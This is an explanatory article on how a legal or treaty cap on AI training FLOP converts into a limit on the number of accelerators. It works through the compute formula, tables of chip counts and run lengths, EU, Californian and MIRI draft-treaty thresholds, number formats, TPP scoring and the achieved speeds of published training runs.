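# Converting a training FLOP cap into a limit on accelerator numbers

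## Training caps and why they are enforced by counting chips

A training cap is a legal or treaty maximum on the computation a developer may use to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of arithmetic steps. Outsiders cannot watch that count grow, so some proposals add a chip limit, which is a maximum on the number of accelerators (the specialised processors used to train AI models) that anyone may keep together without monitoring. A chip limit restricts the speed of computation rather than the total, and a slow machine can still reach a large total if it runs long enough. The number of chips that corresponds to a given cap therefore depends on how long the chips may run.

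### Training, FLOP and FLOP/s

A neural network does a large amount of multiplication and addition. A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by large tables of stored numbers called parameters, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers to predict the next word. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. Training improves the parameters. The computer runs a batch of examples through the network, compares each prediction with the actual next word, and works backwards to find whether raising or lowering each parameter would have reduced the error. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in that direction and repeats the process with the next batch. Developers call the long first phase on broad data pre-training, and the later, more targeted adjustments post-training or fine-tuning.

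Each multiplication or addition in this process is one FLOP. Multiplying a 1,000 × 1,000 table of parameters by a list of 1,000 numbers takes a million multiplications and almost as many additions, or about two million FLOP. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and training passes enormous amounts of text through them, so the totals reach figures such as 10^24 FLOP.

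An accelerator's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). NVIDIA's H100, an accelerator often used as a reference, has a rated peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At that peak, which real training runs do not sustain, a single H100 would take about 32 years to perform 10^24 operations.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, likens the total FLOP used in training to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP/s is then the car's speed. A training cap is like a rule that no car may drive more than 10,000 kilometres, and a chip limit is like a speed limit of 5 kilometres per hour. A car that obeys the speed limit can still cover 10,000 kilometres in 83 days of continuous driving.

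### Why anyone would limit FLOP

Training caps limit a model's training compute, the total FLOP that go into its parameters, because developers can estimate it before the run begins. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, when it may be too late to contain. MIRI, a nonprofit that argues for halting the development of superintelligence, would still rather restrict capabilities than compute, as would most people who worry about dangerous AI.

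Training compute is also a fair guide to a model's ability, at least on average. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the computation used to train a model and the size of its prediction errors. Practical skills improve less smoothly. According to the law-journal article, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored near zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the way the tests are scored. Regulators still face a practical difficulty, because a right answer is often what matters and nobody can predict the training compute at which a particular skill will appear.

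Training computation is a rough guide to capability in other ways too. Better algorithms and data yield more capable models from the same number of operations, and MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. Post-training can improve a model as much as several times more training computation would, at small cost. These factors affect where a cap should sit and how often it should be revised, but not the arithmetic that converts a chosen cap into a number of chips.

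### Reporting thresholds and prohibitions

In the United States and the European Union, government rules set FLOP thresholds above which developers have extra duties, but exceeding them is legal.

The first threshold came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report to the federal government. The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

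The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained on more than 10^25 FLOP matches or exceeds the most advanced models and so carries "systemic risk", which obliges its provider to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents (European Commission, *General FAQ*). Providers may contest the presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting their access to the European market, and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A provider that meets its obligations can still train a model on 10^26 FLOP without breaking the rules.

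California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers who have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model on more than 10^26 operations. According to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026), they must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. Penalties run to $1 million per violation. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets no upper limit on training and directs a state agency to reconsider the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. New York and Illinois have enacted similar transparency laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

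California may go further. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations that include emergency shutdown powers and authority to "cap" recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs its own successor without human input (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The day before, Moses (2026) observed in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that state law sets no substantive standard a model must meet before release.

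In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for MIRI under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, with exemptions for uses such as medical technology. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would immediately rule out new runs of that size. MIRI estimates that a run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

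The rules also differ in what they count. The EU total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California counts the original run plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. MIRI's draft sets a separate, lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before the treaty. One model can therefore have several "training compute" figures, and any conversion into chips depends on the rule's definition.

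### Why count chips

A regulator can enforce a reporting threshold largely from the developer's own records. A company that passes 10^26 FLOP in California has broken no rule, so hiding the run would save it only some paperwork and would risk penalties. European regulators also rely on companies' forecasts. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* says providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of expecting to cross the line, even at the planning stage, because developers of large models must allocate computing resources long beforehand. If crossing the line were prohibited, a developer who wanted to cross it would have a strong reason to falsify the forecast.

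An inspector who distrusts the developer has little to check besides the chips. The FLOP total is recorded in the logs of the machines that did the training. It accumulates during the run, so until it passes 10^24 FLOP, an inspector can't tell from the count whether the run will stop there or continue to 5 × 10^24. Seeing that the chips are busy also proves little, because the same hardware runs finished models for customers. Training produces a file of parameters that doesn't record how many operations went into it and that its owner can copy. MIRI lists external verifiability among the advantages of FLOP thresholds, but attributes it to inspectors' ability to monitor the chips.

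Chips are easier to police because they exist before the training run does. They are also expensive. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, and frontier training takes thousands. The supply chain is narrow too. NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates around 90% of the most advanced processors used in them, two or three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits. The drafters acknowledge that China's growing domestic industry complicates monitoring, but an authority can still record most new chips as they leave a handful of factories.

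Existing chips are harder to track. Sites with more than 100,000 H100s are easy to spot from their size and power draw, and MIRI thinks intelligence services could probably locate sites with around 10,000. It is unsure about sites with 1,000, and expects the search to become quite difficult below 100. Counting chips therefore has a large advantage over checking logs for big clusters, but a smaller one for small clusters. The draft sets its limit at 16 H100-equivalents (an H100-equivalent is the speed of one H100), and MIRI doubts that anyone could reliably monitor clusters of that size.

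Any cluster above the chip limit would have to sit in a declared facility, where inspectors could use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared workloads to check what it was doing. The authorities could therefore enforce the training cap directly in those facilities. Elsewhere nobody would be counting operations, so only the chip limit would prevent runs above the cap. The drafters expect this to work because restricting unmonitored operations per second would make an illegally large run "infeasibly slow".

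The drafters estimate that sixteen H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins, in 7.3 days, and the prohibited 10^24 in about two years. They call the two-year run "somewhat impractical", and MIRI's separate note on the thresholds describes it as "unprecedentedly long and might be detected". Impractical is weaker than infeasible, and a patient developer could still finish the run. Whether the chip limit enforces the cap therefore depends on how long the largest unmonitored cluster would really need and whether anyone would keep it running until the end.

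## The formula that links chips to training compute

A cluster's time to reach a training cap comes from a multiplication. A run's training compute is the number of chips, times the rated speed of each chip, times the fraction of that speed the chips really achieve, times the number of seconds they run. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offers this calculation to developers who need to know whether a model has crossed one of the EU's thresholds. With T for the time, which the Commission writes as L, the formula is:

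C = N × H × U × T

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, H the rated peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, U the utilization, and T the length of the run in seconds. Utilization is the operations credited to training divided by the operations the chips would have performed at peak speed over the same time. In practice it is well below 1. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's research service, explains that chips spend part of a run waiting for data to move through memory or for earlier calculations to finish. H × U is the achieved speed per chip and for most purposes can be treated as one number.

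The European Commission applies the formula to an image generator, which it does not name. The developer reported that training took 200,000 GPU-hours on A100s, an NVIDIA chip older than the H100. (A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour.) The Commission took the A100's peak as 300 trillion FLOP/s and assumed 50% utilization:

200,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 300 trillion FLOP/s × 0.5 ≈ 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP

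The annex rounds this to 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission normally counts a model of this kind as general-purpose. At an assumed utilization of 45%, the same chips running for the same hours would have performed 9.7 × 10^22 FLOP, just under that level.

The calculation doesn't require knowing how many A100s the developer had, because the total is the same whether a thousand of them ran for a little over eight days or 23 ran for about a year.

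### Changing chip numbers and the margin of error

A developer may add chips during a run or move some to other work. The Commission's rule is to split the run into periods with a constant number of chips, apply the formula to each, and add up the results. Suppose a developer trains on 1,000 chips for 60 days and then on 3,000 chips for another 30, and each chip achieves 10^15 FLOP/s. The first 60 days contribute about 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP and the last 30 about 7.8 × 10^24, so the run totals about 1.3 × 10^25. A period with no chips running adds nothing, but whether work that resumes afterwards belongs to the same run depends on the rule's definition of a run.

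If a run uses several types of chip, H is the average of their peaks, weighted by the number of each. For example, 100 H100s and 300 A100s have an average peak of about 470 trillion FLOP/s.

EU guidelines let developers estimate training compute by any method, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. A developer that followed the guidelines could therefore report 9 × 10^24 FLOP after using 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25.

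That much error does limited harm when crossing a threshold only adds duties and the developer has logs. An authority that converts a prohibition into a chip limit is worse off, because it has to guess the achieved speed of chips it can't see. The formula only multiplies, so it does nothing to reduce an error in that guess. If hidden clusters achieve 30% more FLOP/s than the authority assumed, they will reach the cap in 77% of the expected time.

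### From a cap to a number of chips

Rearranging the formula gives the number of chips that would reach a cap C in a given time:

N = C / (H × U × T)

It also gives the time that a given number of chips would need:

T = C / (N × H × U)

An authority setting a chip limit needs the formula for N and must first decide what length of training run to guard against. Anyone checking an existing limit can set N to the largest cluster it permits and use the formula for T to find how long that cluster would take to reach the FLOP cap.

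Multiplying the formula for N by T gives N × T = C / (H × U). The cap and the achieved speed per chip therefore fix the product of chips and time, but not the number of chips or the time separately. A developer with half as many chips can reach the same total compute by running them twice as long.

A convenient unit for this product is the chip-year, which is one chip running for one year. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so a chip that achieves 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 3.15 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. At that speed:

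- 10^24 FLOP is about 32 chip-years.
- 10^25 FLOP is about 320 chip-years.
- 10^26 FLOP is about 3,200 chip-years.

The speed of 10^15 FLOP/s is a round number close to an H100's rated peak with 16-bit numbers. Chips can typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so an H100 could also reach this speed at half of its 8-bit peak. If chips achieve half this speed, twice as many are needed.

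The table below gives the number of chips that would reach each cap, to at most two significant figures. Each number is the chip-years divided by the length of the run.

| Length of run | Cap of 10^24 FLOP | Cap of 10^25 FLOP | Cap of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 390 | 3,900 | 39,000 |
| 90 days | 130 | 1,300 | 13,000 |
| 1 year | 32 | 320 | 3,200 |
| 2 years | 16 | 160 | 1,600 |
| 5 years | 6 | 63 | 630 |

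For the cell at 10^25 FLOP over 90 days, the run lasts 90 × 24 × 3,600 = 7,776,000 seconds. In that time one chip at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 7.776 × 10^21 FLOP. Dividing 10^25 by 7.776 × 10^21 gives 1,286 chips, or about 1,300.

Each column falls by a factor of about 60 from top to bottom, so run length matters more than any plausible error in the other terms. An authority enforcing a cap of 10^24 FLOP could let people keep more than a hundred chips without monitoring if it was sure that nobody would train for longer than 90 days. If it worried about five-year runs, it would have to set the limit at about six chips.

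The entry for 10^24 FLOP over two years is 16 chips, the same as the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s would need about two years to do that much training, which matches the formula if every chip achieves its full 16-bit peak. At half that speed, they would need four years. The Commission's annex gives an example close to this size, a language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. The Commission puts its training compute at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, again assuming 50% utilization. Sixteen H100s could have trained it in about two years and eight months.

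How well a limit of sixteen chips enforces a compute cap depends on the size of the cap. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, sixteen chips would need about 20 years to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 200 years to reach 10^26. If the European and Californian thresholds were prohibitions, a limit that small would be much stricter than necessary to enforce them. But the same sixteen chips would reach MIRI's lower ceiling for further training of existing models, 10^23 FLOP, in about 72 days, which a developer could easily wait even if a two-year run might deter them.

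In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) cites estimates of algorithmic improvement ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. He argues that the cap would have to fall once developers could train dangerous models beneath it. The chip limit would then have to fall in the same proportion to keep the time needed to reach the cap the same. With a cap of 10^23 FLOP and a two-year run, the formula gives 1.6 chips. A limit that low would cover individual workstations, and Barnett expects that controlling compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model.

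### Checking the total from the model's side

Developers can also estimate training compute without knowing anything about the chips. For a large language model in which every parameter takes part in every calculation, the approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters. D is the number of tokens the model trains on, where a token is a chunk of text such as a word or part of a word. Repeated tokens count each time, so a developer who runs 61 billion tokens through a model 164 times has trained it on about 10 trillion.

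The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards from the error takes about twice as many, or four, because the computer has to find each parameter's effect on the error and also pass the error back to the previous layer.

The Commission gives the example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

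6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

The approximation leaves out some computation, notably the part that grows with the length of the text the model considers at once. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%. Only around 5% of that model's training used very long texts, and a model trained mostly on such texts would need the detailed calculation. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, P should include only the parameters in use.

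The two methods agree less closely when outsiders apply them. Erben and colleagues report that the chip-based and model-based estimates typically differed by a factor of about 1.4 in a comparison of 23 models, and by at most about 2 in earlier work. Both gaps are larger than the 30% margin in the Commission's guidelines. Developers' estimates should agree more closely, since developers know their own utilization and token counts, but an inspector who found a factor of 1.5 between the two estimates could not treat it as proof of cheating. Erben and colleagues suggest using the harmonic mean of the two estimates, which lies closer to the smaller one. If the chip-based estimate is 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the model-based estimate is 10^25, the harmonic mean is about 1.3 × 10^25.

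The cross-check can still expose an impossible declaration. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. Running at their full 16-bit peak, those chips would need 27 days to perform the run's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a claim to have trained the model in two weeks with 16-bit numbers would be false. The inspector needs the developer's cooperation for this check, because model size and the amount of training data are often trade secrets. Cloud companies and other chip owners can confirm the hardware figures more easily, which is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware formula for regulation.

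The model-side formula has no term for chips or time. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on 8.3 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP whether the cluster has sixteen chips or sixteen thousand, so a chip limit changes only how long training takes.

### Chips per run and chips per site

The Commission defines N as the number of hardware units used, without mentioning location, so N counts every chip that contributes to the training compute, wherever it is. This can include chips that generate training data as well as those that adjust the model's parameters. If a developer has a model write 100 training examples, keeps the best ten and doesn't publish the data, the Commission counts the compute spent on all 100. The chips that generated the examples therefore count toward N for the time they spent doing so, even if they were in another country. Chips that only tested the model don't count,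 nor do chips that ran exploratory experiments if only the staff's knowledge carried over.

Suppose a developer uses 300 chips in one building for 90 days to train a model, and 100 chips in another building for 30 days to generate the training data. The first building uses 27,000 chip-days and the second uses 3,000, for a total of 30,000. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, the run's training compute under the EU's definition is about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. An inspector who counted only the larger building would get 2.3 × 10^24.

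Chip limits usually apply to a site rather than a run. In the regime Barnett describes, which follows the draft by Scher and colleagues, the training cap applies to a run and the chip limit to each cluster. The table gives chips per run, which translate directly into a limit per site only if each run stays on one site. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) finds from modelling that sites below the draft's limit could together exceed a training cap.

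Barnett suggests that governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their speed, or by lowering the permitted size. A lower limit would bring more small clusters under the rules, making tracking harder and more intrusive. He also points out that a few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, but that the rest could be enough for a large run. N is an absolute number, so an authority that had located 99% of all chips would still need to know how many were in the other 1%.

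## Rated and achieved speed per chip

The formula for training compute uses the achieved speed per chip, H × U, but neither factor is a fixed property of the chip. The rated peak H depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. Utilization U depends on the software, the model and the size of the cluster. Sixteen H100s would take between one and six years to reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP, depending on which defensible values of H and U are used, and newer chips could reach it in a few months.

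### Number formats and rated speed

A floating-point format stores a number much as scientific notation does. One bit holds the sign, a few hold the exponent, which sets the number's size, and the rest hold its leading digits. FP16 uses 16 bits for each number, FP8 uses eight and FP4 uses four. Developers who train in 16 bits usually choose BF16, a variant that covers a wider range of sizes with fewer digits. The H100 runs BF16 at the same speed as FP16.

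A chip runs faster on shorter numbers because a circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers takes up less space than one that multiplies two 16-bit numbers, and because less data has to move between the memory and the circuits. An H100's peak speed doubles from 989 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 to 1,979 trillion in FP8.

Manufacturers calculate these figures by counting circuits, without running a real workload. The basic step is a multiply-accumulate, in which a circuit multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, and engineers count it as two operations. Texas Instruments (2023) gives the calculation for a small vision processor that performs 1,024 multiply-accumulates on 8-bit integers in each clock cycle. At a billion cycles per second, that makes about 2 trillion operations per second. The H100's FP8 peak is about a thousand times higher, but it rests on the same assumption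 that every circuit has two new numbers to multiply in every cycle.

### Sparse figures

NVIDIA lists larger numbers on its H100 product page, 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for FP16 and 3,958 trillion for FP8, both with an asterisk. NVIDIA (2024) explains in a footnote to the chip's data sheet that these speeds assume "sparsity" and are half as high without it.

Sparsity here means that half of the parameters in a table are zero. Multiplying by zero gives zero, so the chip can skip those multiplications, but NVIDIA still counts them in the advertised speed. Skipping them speeds up a finished model whose owner has deliberately set half of its parameters to zero. During ordinary training, nearly every parameter is nonzero and changes at every step, so there is almost nothing to skip. A regulator who counted skipped multiplications would also be counting work that no chip had done. Scher and colleagues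 use only the non-sparse speed in their draft treaty.

The figure of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s is easy to misread because it is both the advertised FP16 speed with sparsity and the FP8 speed without it. An official who copied it from the FP16 row and doubled it for FP8 would calculate half the correct time to reach the cap. The name "H100" is also ambiguous. The University of Tübingen, which has H100s in its computing cluster, lists an SXM version and a slower PCIe version. Without sparsity, the PCIe version reaches about 756 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, roughly a quarter less than the SXM version that the draft treaty uses as its yardstick.

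### Total Processing Performance

A limit on combined speed needs a common scale for chips that have a different speed in each format. Total Processing Performance (TPP), a score that American export controls on chips also use, is the number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulates per second × bits per number

The 2 in the TPP formula converts multiply-accumulates into operations, and speeds are by convention in trillions per second. An H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824 in FP16 and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 in FP8, a difference due to rounding. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 or a TPP of 15,824, so their limit of 16 H100-equivalents corresponds to a TPP of 253,184.

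Two chips with the same score can perform very different numbers of operations per second. Suppose chips A and B both match the H100 in FP16 and FP8, but only chip B has FP4 circuits, which run at 3,956 trillion FLOP/s. Chip B's FP4 score is 3,956 × 4 = 15,824, which equals its FP16 score, so each chip counts as one H100-equivalent even though chip B's maximum speed is twice chip A's.

NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, run FP8 at twice their FP16 speed. They run FP4 at four times the FP16 speed in the GB200 version and six times in the GB300 version, according to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report by NVIDIA. A GB300-type chip with an H100's FP16 speed would therefore score 15,824 in FP16 but 6 × 989 × 4 = 23,736 in FP4. The draft's definition doesn't settle which score counts. An owner could keep sixteen such chips without monitoring under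 the FP16 score, but only ten under the FP4 score.

The draft also limits an unmonitored cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes, the total for sixteen H100s. For slower chips, this can be stricter than the speed limit. For example, the speed limit would allow twenty PCIe H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each, but the memory limit would allow only sixteen.

### How the rules count operations

The European Commission counts all operations equally toward the EU thresholds, whatever their format. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues count either the raw number of operations or the FP16 equivalent, whichever is higher. If the conversion is by bit length, as in TPP, an FP8 operation counts as half an FP16 operation, so the raw count applies. The two rules therefore agree on any run in FP16, FP8 or FP4, but differ above 16 bits. A run of 6 × 10^23 operations in FP32 would count as 6 × 10^23 FLOP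 under the EU rule and 1.2 × 10^24 under the draft treaty, which would prohibit it. Hardly anyone trains a large model mainly in FP32, so the difference rarely matters.

Counting low-precision operations in full keeps the cap tied to the number of parameters and training tokens, because training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations in any format. If a rule counted each FP4 operation as a quarter of an operation, a developer could switch from FP16 to FP4 and train the same model on four times as many tokens under the same cap.

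The draft's chip limit, however, uses a different unit from its cap. An FP4 operation per second counts a quarter as much toward the TPP limit as an FP16 operation per second, but FP4 and FP16 operations count equally toward the cap. Clusters with the same TPP therefore reach the cap twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16, and four times as fast in FP4. Measuring the cap in bit-weighted operations would remove this mismatch, so sixteen H100-equivalents would need two years at peak in every format, but FP4 operations would again count for less toward the cap.

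### Can developers train in FP4?

The mismatch matters because it is possible to train a good model in FP4. An FP4 number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. NVIDIA's version of the format, NVFP4, works around this limit by giving each block of 16 numbers a shared scale. If the largest number in a block is 0.012, the scale is 0.002, so 0.012 becomes 6. A value of 0.0071 in the same block becomes 3.55, which the chip rounds to 4 and reads back as 0.008. A value of 0.0004 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero.

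Rounding errors that lean in one direction add up over trillions of tokens. NVIDIA's researchers therefore round the gradients, the corrections that the backward pass computes for the parameters, at random. A value of 3.55 is rounded up to 4 55% of the time and down to 3 45% of the time, so the result is right on average. They also mix the numbers within a block before some of the multiplications, so that one unusually large value doesn't push the others to zero.

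Researchers trained a model with 12 billion parameters mostly in FP4 on 10 trillion tokens, using about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, and trained the same model in FP8 for comparison. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the FP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. Average coding scores fell from 59.5% to 56.7%, which the researchers suspect was partly noise. Training diverged, meaning that the errors grew instead of shrinking, when they put every layer in FP4, so they kept 16% of the network's main layers in BF16.

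According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), that work simulated FP4, so it tested accuracy, not speed. NVIDIA used the real FP4 circuits for its later models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model with 12 billion active parameters on 25 trillion tokens, or about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the approximation 6 × parameters × tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) trained a model with 55 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, or about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Both runs would be illegal under a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

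At three points in the Ultra run, NVIDIA's engineers copied the model, switched the copy to BF16 and trained it on another 74 billion tokens. On average, the FP4 model's prediction error was less than 0.4% higher than the copy's. Training diverged late in the run, but the BF16 copy diverged too, so FP4 was probably not the cause.

FP4 training still has drawbacks. During the Super run, 7% of the gradient values ended up at exactly zero, and NVIDIA's engineers think the short format contributed to this. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (Agrusa, Panferov et al., 2026) compared several FP4 recipes on models trained with up to a trillion tokens. The best recipe's final prediction error was less than 1.2% above BF16's on one model and less than 0.81% above it on another, but the recipe diverged after about 300 billion tokens when every layer was in FP4. In the same study, weaker recipes often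 looked better early in training, so short tests can't show whether a new recipe will last. An evader would do best to copy one of the published recipes that NVIDIA has already run for trillions of tokens.

### Time to cap in each format

The layers that stay in BF16 take a large share of the time. Suppose 15% of the operations run in BF16 and 85% in FP4 at four times the speed. If a run entirely in BF16 takes one unit of time, the mixed run takes:

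0.15 + 0.85 / 4 = 0.3625

The cluster is therefore 2.8 times as fast as in BF16, not four times, because it spends 41% of its time on the 15% of the work that stays in BF16. With FP4 at six times the BF16 speed, the cluster is 3.4 times as fast overall. NVIDIA's researchers say developers could run the sensitive layers in FP8 instead, which would raise these figures to 3.5 and 4.6 times.

The table shows how long 16 H100-equivalents would take to reach 10^24 FLOP if they ran at peak speed without interruption. Blackwell chips are converted to H100-equivalents based on their FP16 speed.

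| Chips and format | Trillion FLOP/s per H100-equivalent | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Any, FP16 | 989 | 2 years |
| H100 or Blackwell, FP8 | 1,979 | 1 year |
| GB200, 85% FP4 and 15% BF16 | 2,730 | 8.7 months |
| GB300, 85% FP4 and 15% BF16 | 3,390 | 7 months |
| GB200, FP4 throughout | 3,960 | 6 months |
| GB300, FP4 throughout | 5,930 | 4 months |

If the FP4 score determined how many GB300 chips an owner could keep, the time in the last row would also be about six months. Nobody has yet kept a large model stable with FP4 throughout, so the two bottom rows are theoretical limits. Developers already do the kind of training shown in the mixed rows. Under the draft's lower cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models, the times are a tenth as long, or about three weeks for the mixed GB300 run.

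### What utilization measures

Real chips run below these peaks, and "utilization" can refer to three percentages that differ widely. Standard monitoring software reports the share of time a chip was running at least one program, so a chip that spends most of a second waiting for data can still show 100%. Uptime is the share of calendar time in which the training run was making progress, and it falls when hardware fails. Utilization in the formula counts only the operations credited to training, so both waiting and downtime lower it.

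If a cluster of H100s trains for 90% of calendar time and performs 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip while training, its chips reach 40% of their FP16 peak during training and 36% averaged over calendar time. Monitoring software may nevertheless report that the chips are busy for almost all of the training time. An inspector who used that busy figure as utilization would overestimate the FLOP total by a factor of about 2.5.

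To save memory, developers often discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. The European Commission does not count this recomputation as training compute. The forward pass takes about two of the six operations per parameter and token, so a developer who recomputed all of it would perform eight operations for every six that count. Even chips running at peak speed would then have a utilization of only 75%.

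Utilization also depends on which peak speed it is measured against. The Commission assumes 50% of the H100's FP16 peak in its examples, or about 495 trillion FLOP/s. Scher and colleagues also assume 50%, but of the FP8 peak, which gives 989 trillion FLOP/s. They call their assumptions "realistic but optimistic". Their speed is double the Commission's and equals the full FP16 peak, so their estimate of two years for sixteen H100s matches a calculation at that peak.

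### Achieved speed in published runs

Dividing a run's total FLOP by its chip-seconds gives the achieved speed without any assumption about the peak. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and accounts of the run often put its length at 54 days. That makes:

3.8 × 10^25 / (16,384 × 54 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip

This is half the FP16 peak, as the Commission assumes. The figure is probably too high, because the 54 days appear to be only the period in which Meta counted interruptions, and the whole run took longer. If it took 75 days, each chip achieved about 3.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 36% of the peak.

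The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train DeepSeek-V3, with a total of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP:

3.3 × 10^24 / (2.8 million × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip

DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed in FP8 and FP16 but slower links between chips. The achieved speed is 33% of the FP16 peak but only 17% of the FP8 peak, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in FP8.

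DeepSeek thus used a faster number format than Meta, which trained in 16 bits, but got no more operations per second from each chip. Differences between the models may explain part of this. In a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, tokens have to travel to the chips that hold the parts of the network that will process them, and DeepSeek's chips had slower links than Meta's. Faster arithmetic also doesn't shorten the time a chip spends waiting for data, so doubling a chip's peak speed won't necessarily double its achieved speed.

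The next table applies these speeds to sixteen H100s and a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

| Assumed speed of one H100 | Trillion FLOP/s | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 peak | 1,979 | 1 year |
| 50% of FP8 peak, as in Scher and colleagues | 989 | 2 years |
| Llama 3.1 405B, if the run took 54 days | 500 | 4 years |
| Llama 3.1 405B, if the run took 75 days | 360 | 5.5 years |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 330 | 6 years |

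Both runs date from 2024, before large-scale FP4 training. Calculating achieved speed from a total such as the 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* also requires the chip-hours, but the effect of FP4 can be estimated. If Blackwell chips reached 17% of their mixed FP4 peak, as DeepSeek's chips did of their FP8 peak, sixteen H100-equivalents would need about 4.4 years on GB200 chips or 3.5 years on GB300 chips. At the 50% that Scher and colleagues assume, the times would be about 17 and 14 months. The true percentage may be closer to 17%, because faster arithmetic makes waiting for data a larger share of the total time, although FP4 numbers shorten the wait by taking up half as much memory as FP8 numbers.

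The published speeds also come from clusters far larger than sixteen chips. An evader's sixteen H100s would fit in two servers, so they would have less data to send over slow connections. They may well achieve a higher speed per chip than Meta's did in a frontier run.

### Peak speed for a guarantee, achieved speed for a forecast

To guarantee that no permitted cluster can reach the cap within a given time, an authority has to assume that chips run at peak speed, because it can't see how well a hidden cluster runs. Better software can bring a chip closer to its peak but never past it. Sixteen H100s therefore need at least one year to reach the cap, while the six-year figure is based on the speed one company achieved with one model.

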